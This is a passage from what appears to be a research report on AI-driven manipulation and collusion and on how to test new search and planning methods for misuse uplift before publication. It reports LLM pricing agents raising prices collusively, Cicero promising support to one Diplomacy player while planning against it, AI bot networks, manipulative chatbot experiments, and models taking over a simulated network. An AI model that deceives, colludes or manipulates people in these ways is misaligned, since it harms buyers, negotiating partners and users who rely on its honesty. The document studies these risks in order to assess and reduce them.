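α sets how quickly the program learns, s′ is the situation in the next round, and the last term is the best estimate in that situation, multiplied by a discount factor δ. Undercutting the rival brings a high profit at once, but if the rival then cuts its price too, the next situation is worth less. With enough experience, the estimate for undercutting can fall below the estimate for keeping the price high.

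To check that this was happening, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and both returned to high prices over the next several rounds. That response distinguishes collusion from a failure to find the best price. Cooperation was weaker with more sellers, and Δ fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

Critics doubt that pricing programs would learn to collude in a real market. Learning took several hundred thousand rounds, and a shop that changed its price every minute would need about a year to complete 500,000. Sellers could train their programs in simulation first, but Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that programs which had learned to collude with one partner generally stopped when they met another. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the algorithm's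 workings in detail and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, traced some of the high prices to programs that stop exploring before they discover that undercutting is profitable.

Language models weaken the objection about slow learning, because they start with a general understanding of prices and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. They told it to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices rose well above the competitive level. Small, apparently harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and the models' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*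 (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues found that models selling several products could divide the market between them. However, both studies used small, stable markets with few sellers, where cooperation is easiest.

Evidence from an actual market is indirect. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at those without, and where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This fits collusion better than a general gain in efficiency, but it does not show what the programs had learned.

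### Look-ahead and collusion

Whether look-ahead makes collusion easier depends on what a program predicts about its rival. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller who undercuts a rival charging 1.92 can earn about 0.412 for one round. A planner that looks one round ahead will do so, because keeping the price high earns only 0.337. Now suppose that the rival would respond by competing from then on. Over two rounds, undercutting earns about 0.63 and keeping the price high earns about 0.67. If the rounds continue indefinitely, staying high is better whenever δ is above

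(0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4

Calvano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 in their pricing simulations. Looking ahead makes collusion easier when rivals retaliate against price cuts and the planner can predict that retaliation. If the simulator holds the rival's price fixed, undercutting looks more profitable over any number of rounds, so the planner will compete.

Better prediction can also remove high prices that come from poor learning. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. When neither kind gave weight to future profits, the first could end up near monopoly prices, while the second reached competitive ones. An assessor should therefore worry more about a method that predicts how rivals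 will react than about one that finds the best price for the current round faster.

Neither seller has to intend the result, but it counts as misuse once a company works out why its margins have risen and keeps using the program unchanged.

### Cicero: choosing moves and messages together

Pricing programs influence their rivals only through prices, whereas the seven players in the board game Diplomacy negotiate in private. They then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. Cicero, a program built at Meta, played the game by combining planning with a language model (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning*, 2022).

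Cicero first predicted each player's likely moves from the board and the conversations so far. It then revised those predictions, weighing how well a move would pay against how likely a human would be to make it. In simplified form, the rule is

probability of move a ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose the move, Q(a) is its predicted value, and λ sets how closely the program keeps to human habits. Suppose that a human would keep an alliance 90% of the time and attack the ally 10% of the time, and that the predicted values are 0.3 and 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the probability of attacking is 45%. With λ at 0.05, it is 86%. One setting can thus turn a mostly loyal player into a mostly treacherous one, with the same language model and the same search.

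Cicero then gave its language model the move it planned to make and the move it was trying to get the other player to make, and the model wrote messages to match. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical or would probably lead to a worse position. Search therefore set the purpose of each message and helped determine whether Cicero sent it.

In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its developers tried to keep it honest by tying its messages to the moves it planned at the time. But it planned again as the negotiations went on, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and break it a few minutes later. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) also describes cases that were more deliberate. In one, Cicero agreed with Germany to move against England and then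 assured England of its support.

Negotiation may have contributed less to these wins than the design suggests. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and concluded that Cicero won mainly through better tactics and was weak at persuasion and deception. Cicero's language model was small by current standards. Today's models persuade people far better, as the experiments on political conversation showed, so a similar planner paired with one might gain much more from negotiating. Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most negotiations lack.

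### Coordinated AI accounts

On a social platform, one operator can use many accounts to test messages on real people. The accounts post different versions, a program records the replies, and the next round uses more of the versions that drew the most replies. Reliably distinguishing a 3% reply rate from a 2% one takes about 3,800 viewers per version. A single account with 50 viewers per post would need 77 posts for each version. A thousand such accounts reach 50,000 viewers with one post each, enough to test 13 versions at the same time. An algorithm that learns from fewer trials would give a small network some of the advantages of a large one.

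Researchers have observed parts of this process. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet*, identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to promote suspicious websites and spread harmful comments. They found the network because some accounts had posted the model's standard refusals. A more careful operator would have avoided this, so the known cases probably under-represent competent operators. In 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum, tailoring some to guesses about the person they were answering. Neither case involved a network that adjusted its own strategy automatically.

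Commercial services come closer to a complete loop, although they target AI search tools. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid one of these services $14 to promote an invented research topic. The service posted about the topic on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search tool cited a post within another hour. Some of these services also advertise that they monitor AI answers, which would let them see quickly what had worked.

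In the researchers' own tests, one article on a site that the tools often cited had more effect than over 20 matching posts elsewhere. Search algorithms are well suited to finding such sites. However, the $14 purchase was a single case, and the study does not show that the service adapted its posts automatically.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI accounts with lasting identities and shared memory that would infiltrate communities, fake public agreement and refine their messages through constant testing. The complete version is still a forecast, though every component exists and current agents can already work in large teams. But the accounts would need an audience, and platforms remove the networks they detect. The operator would also be maximising a proxy objective, because replies are a poor measure of changed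 opinions, and might end up with a network that starts many arguments without changing many votes.

### The four settings compared

The evidence is strongest where feedback is quick and researchers can run controlled experiments, which is not necessarily where the harm would be greatest.

| | Conversation | Feeds | Markets | Games and platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the objective | The chatbot's operator | The platform; users can only send signals | Each seller separately | The developer in a game; whoever runs the accounts on a platform |
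| What the system simulates | One person's replies, or the score of each draft | Clicks, viewing and return visits; rarely changes in interests | Demand and rivals' reactions | Other players' moves; on platforms, operators can test on real people |
| How fast feedback comes | Minutes for a payment or cancellation, weeks for a romance scam | Seconds for a click, months for retention or changed preferences | Minutes to days, depending on how often prices change | Minutes for a move or reply, much longer for a changed opinion |
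| Who is harmed | Customers and targets of fraud | Users, and others affected by their changed views | Buyers | Rival players and negotiating partners; members of online communities |
| How strong the evidence is | Strong for persuasion, limited for what search adds, thin for fraud | Good that feeds change behaviour and some opinions; only simulations of planned preference change | Many simulations of collusion; indirect evidence from petrol stations | Strong for planning in Diplomacy; AI accounts observed, but self-adapting networks mostly forecast |

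## Testing for uplift before release

Most experiments on chatbots, feeds and pricing programs measure what a whole system does to people. A test for uplift has to isolate what one advance contributes, so it compares two systems that differ only in their search or learning method. Liu and Beam's tree search is a suitable candidate, because it could plan a chatbot's messages but its developers tried it only on tic-tac-toe and simulated household tasks. To test it, an assessor would:

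1. Name the harmful outcome in terms that someone can count. "Manipulation" is too vague, but researchers can count the people who hand over money after a false statement.
2. Choose the best existing method as the baseline. Here that means ordinary tree search and best-of-n sampling, both with a current language model and good instructions.
3. Match the computing cost, so that both methods spend the same amount on each message.
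4. Vary the search budget, for example from 10 simulations per message to 30, 100 and 300.
5. Measure side effects as well as the outcome, such as false claims, pressure on people who have already refused, and regret a week later.

The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Yu and colleagues built GDP-Zero, which plans a chatbot's replies to persuade people to donate to charity. At ten simulations per reply, it won 51% of comparisons with a chatbot that did no planning, and 58% after they gave untried moves a higher starting score. Testers who tuned only the new method could report seven points of uplift that tuning the old method could also have produced.

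Which resources a test should match depends on the operator. A fraudster who works by email cares mostly about dollars per message, whereas a telephone company also cares about how many seconds each reply takes. One-off requirements, such as training data, matter too. Hackenburg and colleagues needed 56,283 conversations to train the reward model that chose their chatbots' replies, and a small fraud ring could not easily collect that many. If a new learning algorithm needed only 2,000, a test that matched only dollars and seconds per message would miss most of its uplift.

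### Several budgets instead of one

An assessor who tested GDP-Zero only at 10 simulations, with its original settings, would have called it harmless and missed the advantage it gained at 50. With so few simulations, a search method hardly moves beyond the policy's first guesses, so the test doesn't show its value. In the telephone company example, the program first tries the false warning in its 18th simulation, so a test with 15 simulations per message would never produce that warning.

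A new method can also match the old one at a low budget but outperform it at a higher one. Suppose the old method raises donations by 2 percentage points at 10 simulations and 3 points at 1,000, while the new one raises them by 2 and 7. The uplift is zero at the lower budget and 4 points at the higher one. Operators who can run only 10 simulations today may be able to run 1,000 when computation gets cheaper, and nobody can withdraw the algorithm once it has been published.

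Extra search usually improves results slowly, so the search budgets should rise by multiples rather than in equal steps. The highest budget should exceed what a likely operator would pay for, partly to show whether results start to get worse as the search over-optimises its score.

Security testers already report results this way. In April 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and plotted the steps each completed against the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processed, up to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but would have scored zero on a test that counted only finished attacks. A fraud test could similarly record whether people disclosed personal details or agreed to pay, as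 well as whether they paid.

### Simulated users, language-model judges and people

Testing with simulated users takes few enough resources to do at every budget. Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to people. El and Zou trained a model on the choices of simulated customers, and real people then preferred its sales pitches in 56% of comparisons. But simulated users can be far too compliant, like the sellers in Wang and colleagues' bargaining test, who almost always agreed to a deal.

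If the same language model plays the user during a planning method's search and again during the test, the method's score will count replies that work only on that model. An assessor should therefore use a different model for the test, and preferably several.

Language models can also judge transcripts, but how well they do it depends on the question. When Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers count the checkable claims in a set of conversations, their counts correlated at 0.87. That is good enough for tracking whether a planner makes a chatbot assert more. Counting claims is easier than judging whether they are true, and much easier than judging whether they will change someone's mind. In the GDP-Zero tests, ChatGPT preferred the planned replies and crowdworkers found the planned chatbot more convincing. But the crowdworkers rated whole conversations, so their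 ratings cannot confirm ChatGPT's choices between single replies.

Even in tests with human participants, the result can depend on which question they are asked. On a five-point scale, Yu and colleagues' crowdworkers gave the planned chatbot 4.30 for increasing their intention to donate and the unplanned one 3.77, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations. When they were asked how likely they were to donate, the difference between the chatbots was only 0.16 standard deviations. People may say that a pleasant chatbot influenced them even when it barely changed what they plan to do, and neither question measures whether they actually donate.

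*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) argues that a benchmark cannot show that a model manipulates people, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes a belief or acts differently. The paper reports nine Google DeepMind studies of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, and rated it again. They then decided whether to commit in principle and whether to commit money.

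For some participants, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. For others, they gave it the hidden goal without the tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive. A control group turned over information cards that also favoured one side. This is a sensible control, because one-sided information can change opinions without a chatbot. To measure the effect of search, an assessor would add a group that talks to the same model with the same instructions but without search.

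The model changed beliefs and behaviour in these experiments, but results differed between countries and topics. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health and that success in one area did not predict success in another, so a planner that fails to sell dietary supplements could still be good at selling investments.

Simulated users and language-model judges are most useful for finding the budgets at which a new method starts to differ from the old one, and for counting side effects. Measuring the size of the uplift requires tests with people, at least for the baseline and the highest budget.

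### How many people a test needs

Suppose that a test compares two groups of equal size. The number of people in each group should be about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). Halving δ quadruples the number of people needed.

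| Difference to detect | Standard deviation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of donating rises from 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.38 | 630 |
| Opinion moves by 2.3 points out of 100 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Opinion moves by 0.6 points out of 100 | 20 | 17,400 |

The first row uses the figures from GDP-Zero's human test, which had 35 people in one group and 40 in the other. With groups this small, the test had only about a one in ten chance of detecting a difference of that size. Its result is compatible with planning lowering the chance of a donation by 0.11 or raising it by 0.23, so the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that planning is harmless.

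The other two rows correspond to the gains that Hackenburg and colleagues got from choosing among drafts, first for open models and then for frontier models. Few assessors could afford to recruit enough people to detect the smaller gain. Testing several budgets also multiplies the number of people needed. Two methods at four budgets make eight groups, or about 5,000 people even for the donation test, which is a good reason to test the middle budgets on simulated users instead.

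Recording each person's opinion before the conversation and adjusting for it reduces the number of participants a test needs, by about half if opinions before and after the conversation have a correlation of 0.7.

An assessor who wants to clear a method should decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying. The method passes only if the whole uncertainty range lies below that effect. For example, if two groups of 630 show no difference in the chance of donating, the range runs from −0.04 to 0.04. That would rule out a rise of 0.05, but not one of 0.03.

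Rare harms need separate treatment because a small test group may include none of the few people affected. Misleading messages are easier to study because an assessor can generate them without recruiting participants. The share of misleading messages from El and Zou's sales model rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, and detecting a rise that small requires about 36,000 messages from each version. A language model would have to label most of them, with people checking a sample.

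### Consent, harmless goals and debriefing

It would be unethical to let a planner defraud people in order to test whether it does. Akbulut and colleagues accept that experimenters must not cause participants real harm, so they measured mild effects as an indicator of more serious ones. An ethics board inside Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

Participants should agree beforehand to talk to an AI system that may try to influence them. The University of Zurich researchers who posted undisclosed AI comments on Reddit did not ask the people they were arguing with for this consent. Telling participants the system's exact goal would spoil the experiment, so the full explanation has to wait until afterwards.

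Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. The quiz is worth copying because a false belief acquired in a test could last if the participant does not understand the correction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

A harmless goal can still resemble fraud fairly closely. An assessor could give each participant a £2 bonus, let the chatbot try to obtain it under a false pretext, and pay everyone in full at the end. This would measure whether people part with money because of a lie, without costing them anything. It would need approval from an ethics board, and it could not reproduce the fear of losing one's savings. According to King, Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study more serious situations, such as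 conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

### Reporting cost and conditions

A success rate means little without the cost of each success and the conditions of the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) is a good example of how to report all three, although it concerns computer security and covers whole models instead of a search method. It describes how three OpenAI models tried, without human help, to take control of a simulated company network in which the designers had deliberately left no way in.

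| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two newer models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra cost 61% less than the other, a difference that success rates alone don't show. The same can happen with search methods, when an old and a new planner both persuade nearly every simulated user but one needs far fewer simulations.

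The median is also more informative than the best-known figure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with a run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the typical time and cost. Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack, that it was smaller and simpler than most real ones, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions made the task easier. However, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved the results, and AISI did not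 measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

To interpret a test of a conversational planner, readers need to know the model and its version, the state of its safeguards, the number of calls per message and the number of abandoned conversations. They also need to know whether participants could stop to consult someone, because a person who can ring her bank halfway through a conversation is harder to defraud than one who has to answer within a minute.

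### How developers test for manipulation

AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and two of the largest disagree about whether to set one for manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a level at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). A company representative told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

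Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1 from April 2026, includes a level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", enough that one could reasonably expect additional severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory and does not attach a number to it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses Gemini 4 Argon under the framework.

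Some of the framework's rules suit search well. Google tries to give models suitable software and enough computation during its tests, to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. It also reassesses a later version of a model if new capabilities could undermine the earlier conclusion. But these rules apply to new versions. If an outside team published a planner that made an existing version more manipulative, Google might learn of it only through its monitoring after release.

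OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks. The original version tracked it alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out in April 2025 and tracks three areas. OpenAI's recent models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion by then, as Axios noted in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

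Under the new criteria, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly, because people have always persuaded each other and the harm usually builds gradually. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In August 2026, OpenAI was still applying the framework and could not rule out that a forthcoming model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

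OpenAI's decision is defensible. A threshold designed for catastrophes may never apply to persuasion, and the company can respond to misuse as it appears. Even Google's framework advises against costly security measures for manipulation, on the grounds that the harm happens more slowly and society can defend itself. The effects of political persuasion also fade over several months, which supports this view.

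At the time, Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe objected that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its other policies, rather than as a core risk (Fortune, 2025). Campaigning rules bind only OpenAI's own customers, and investigators find misuse only after it has begun. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that small harms to individuals can become large ones across a society. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also criticised OpenAI for ending a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are models given further training. This matters for search because an operator can fine-tune a model on the replies that a search selected.

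OpenAI's arguments are good reasons not to handle a persuasive model like a biological weapon, but they are weaker reasons to stop testing for manipulation, because a company can test for it and still decide that the result calls for no special security. Without regular tests, outsiders have no recent baseline against which to judge a new planner. Google's approach is better on this point, although *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, criticises the framework's reliance on Google's own judgement. Neither company's framework would help the telephone company's customers much, because a false warning about a phone number falls far short of the large-scale, severe harm that either framework covers.

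### How a test can mislead

A weak baseline makes almost any method look powerful. When ChatGPT judged replies in the charity conversations, it preferred GDP-Zero's to the human-written ones about 90% of the time, but it also preferred ChatGPT's replies without planning 89% of the time, so the search added little by this measure. Google's framework measures additional harm against a world without generative AI. That baseline is fair for judging a whole model, but using it to test a search method would count everything the language model can already do as uplift from the search.

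A harmless stand-in task can overstate or understate the uplift on a harmful one. GDP-Zero's participants already put their chance of donating at 73% when the system did no planning, which left little room for improvement. Strangers who receive a message from a supposed bank start out much less willing, so a planner could have more effect on them, or none. A model may also refuse to write a fraudulent message but agree to write a charity appeal. An assessor should test refusals separately, on the models that a fraudster could run.

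Asking people whether they felt manipulated, as in GDP-Zero's human test, is a poor measure of harm because people can be manipulated without noticing. Counting manipulative tactics in the transcripts does not solve the problem, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. They treat manipulation attempts as a harm in their own right, and it makes sense to report them, but separately from what people believed and did.

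Results also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building its hardest network, and OpenAI's models solved it on their first attempt. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months three months later. At the first rate, it would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. Newer models then outpaced the revised estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

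Persuasion may not advance at the same speed as hacking, but planners use the same general models. AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the best models in security tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in later tests, although it cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps as quickly. A test report should therefore give the exact model versions and the date. The assessor should also keep the instructions, simulated users and scoring programs, so that someone can repeat the comparison when a stronger model comes out.

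## Estimating what publication adds to the risk

Publishing a new method adds harm only through people who can use it and would not otherwise have had it. Publication may also help people who defend against misuse. It can therefore add little risk even when an assessor has measured a large uplift, for example because every likely attacker already has something just as good.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. It leaves out the general benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a paper that helps attackers more by these factors may still be worth publishing.

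### Attackers and the Goldilocks zone

An attacker gains nothing from a paper if he would have acquired the knowledge anyway, perhaps by discovering it himself or getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. He also gains nothing if he cannot absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends on whether he reads and understands research and on how much else he needs. A paper on tree search, for example, does not supply a language model, a user simulator or a list of telephone numbers. Research on defences can help him too, because knowing how a fraud detector works may let him write messages that it misses.

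Publication matters most to actors in the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. Suppose 100 fraud groups want a better planner for their chatbots. Ten could devise the new method themselves, and another 20 could build it from a paper. Publishing the paper gives the method to those 20. If 40 more groups could run finished code but not write it, publishing the code as well raises the number of groups that gain the method from 20 to 60.

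Which actors a publication helps depends on what the researchers publish. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a deep scientific insight helps even very capable actors who could not quite have reached it themselves, code helps less capable ones, and trained models help those who cannot afford the training. They also advise assessors to consider all potential wrongdoers together. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could reproduce almost anything, but a paper can still help the many groups that have no such researchers.

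The framework dates from 2020, before software agents could turn a paper into working code. Such agents probably extend the zone to people with much less skill, which makes withholding code a weaker precaution. They may also help capable attackers discover methods independently, in which case publication adds less to the risk. An assessor can check the first effect by giving a current agent the draft paper and timing how long it takes to produce a working planner.

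### Why defenders may gain less

Defenders also differ in what they already know and can apply. Shevlane and Dafoe add three considerations for defenders: how many more people will work on a solution once the research is public, whether an effective solution exists, and how much effort and money it takes to spread.

Software flaws do well on all of these. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it to millions of computers. Physical locks do worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's master-key system by hand.

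Many weaknesses that AI exploits are social, and Shevlane and Dafoe argue that these are harder still to patch. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that they can't change quickly. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging real people. Attackers can also test their output against a detector and keep only what gets through.

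The same difficulty arises with a better planner for fraudulent messages. A bank can tell its customers to hang up and ring back on a known number, but it has to persuade each customer to do this when they are frightened. Other interactive systems are easier to repair. A platform can make a single change to how its feed ranks posts, and the telephone company can stop its chatbot from sending false warnings. The obstacle in these cases is that the operator may not want to make the change.

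An honest operator benefits more clearly from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe mostly discuss deliberate attacks, but they suggest also applying their framework to accidents, where the remedy is often to fix the technology. If a paper reports that a search method starts to find false and frightening messages at high search budgets, an honest operator knows what to test before installing the upgrade. A fraudster can use the same finding to set a budget high enough to produce such messages.

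Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases. They based this on a comparison of fields and did not measure how many attacks any AI paper caused or prevented. Their conclusion is therefore a reason to examine a particular algorithm, but it doesn't settle whether publishing that algorithm would help attackers more.

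### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They exclude the arguments, often used to defend publication, that another team will soon publish the same thing or that the paper adds only a little to what is already known.

If 20 teams each make planning 5% faster, together they make it about 2.7 times as fast (1.05²⁰). Each team can truthfully say that its contribution hardly matters, and nobody considers the combined effect. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend assessing a whole line of research and the methods likely to follow from it. For example, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, one objection was that its text was too hard to steer for disinformation, but other researchers soon built models that wrote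 an article to match a given headline.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of a model whose parameters anyone can download as the risk it adds to that from existing technology, including closed models and ordinary web search. Under the paper's framework, an assessor identifies a threat, estimates the existing risk, and considers the defences already in place. The assessor then examines the evidence for additional risk, how easy it is to defend against that risk, and the assumptions behind the whole estimate. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

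The two approaches often lead to the same conclusion. If fraudsters could easily devise a planner themselves, publishing it adds less risk under either approach. The approaches differ on a paper that improves slightly on published work, such as the twentieth of those 5% gains. Its marginal risk is close to zero, so Kapoor and colleagues' method would give little reason to withhold it. Someone who follows Shevlane and Dafoe would ask whether all 20 papers should be published, and might decide against publishing them all.

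The weakness of their rule is that a single team does not decide for the whole field. If the other 19 teams publish, the twentieth loses the benefits of its work by holding back and protects almost nobody. But the baseline for marginal risk moves, because every published paper becomes part of what is "already available" when the next team makes its estimate. Researchers can therefore assess each paper's marginal risk carefully for years and never notice how much risk the papers have added in total.

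Each question suits a different decision-maker. A conference or a large laboratory sets rules that cover many papers, so it should ask what the whole line of research adds to the risk. A team with one paper should estimate the marginal risk, because that is what its choice affects, and state in a sentence which line of research the paper belongs to. In either case, anyone who argues that someone will publish the work eventually should name the competing work and say how soon it is likely to appear, because the claim alone is not an estimate.

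### How efficiency gains spread capability

Many advances in learning algorithms let developers do the same thing with less computation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse who benefits. They write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment of i dollars as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Progress in either lowers the price of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given investment buys, so people who could already afford the old level can reach a higher one (the performance effect).

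The access effect can be large. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders generally encounter a new capability first, whether useful or dangerous. Smaller companies reach it later, and individuals later still. By then, the biggest spenders have something better, which they may be able to use for defence.

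That delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it may protect them less than it appears to against some misuses in conversation and markets. The leaders' advantage shrinks wherever extra performance stops being useful. If a small model can already write a convincing fake message from a bank, a much better one may add little, so a fraudster using the small model has caught up for his purposes. Pilz and colleagues expect the reverse in trading and other contests, because being slightly better than a rival can win nearly everything.

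The two effects come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applies them to training data. That version is at least as relevant to manipulation. If an algorithm needed far fewer recorded conversations to train a reward model for persuasion, a small fraud ring could train one, and the telephone company could train a separate one for each type of customer.

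The simple model assumes that everyone gets each advance at the same time. But Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies increasingly keep their algorithms secret, and that these algorithms spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. Publishing a previously unpublished method therefore produces most of its access effect. If the leading companies already use the method, publication adds little to their performance but greatly improves everyone else's.

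### How fast algorithms improve

To express an efficiency gain as time, an assessor needs to know how quickly the computation required for a given capability is falling anyway. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) a year, or about six.

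This figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which Llama family k comes from and allowing for statistical error. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9. Better training data also count as algorithmic progress here, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for much of the gain.

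Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the least computation used to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A critic in the forum discussion of that paper objected that this result comes largely from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much computation to reach their level that almost any successor looks like a great advance.

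Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This would be a change from the decade before 2023, when extra computation contributed more than better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), whereas outsiders had assumed much more.

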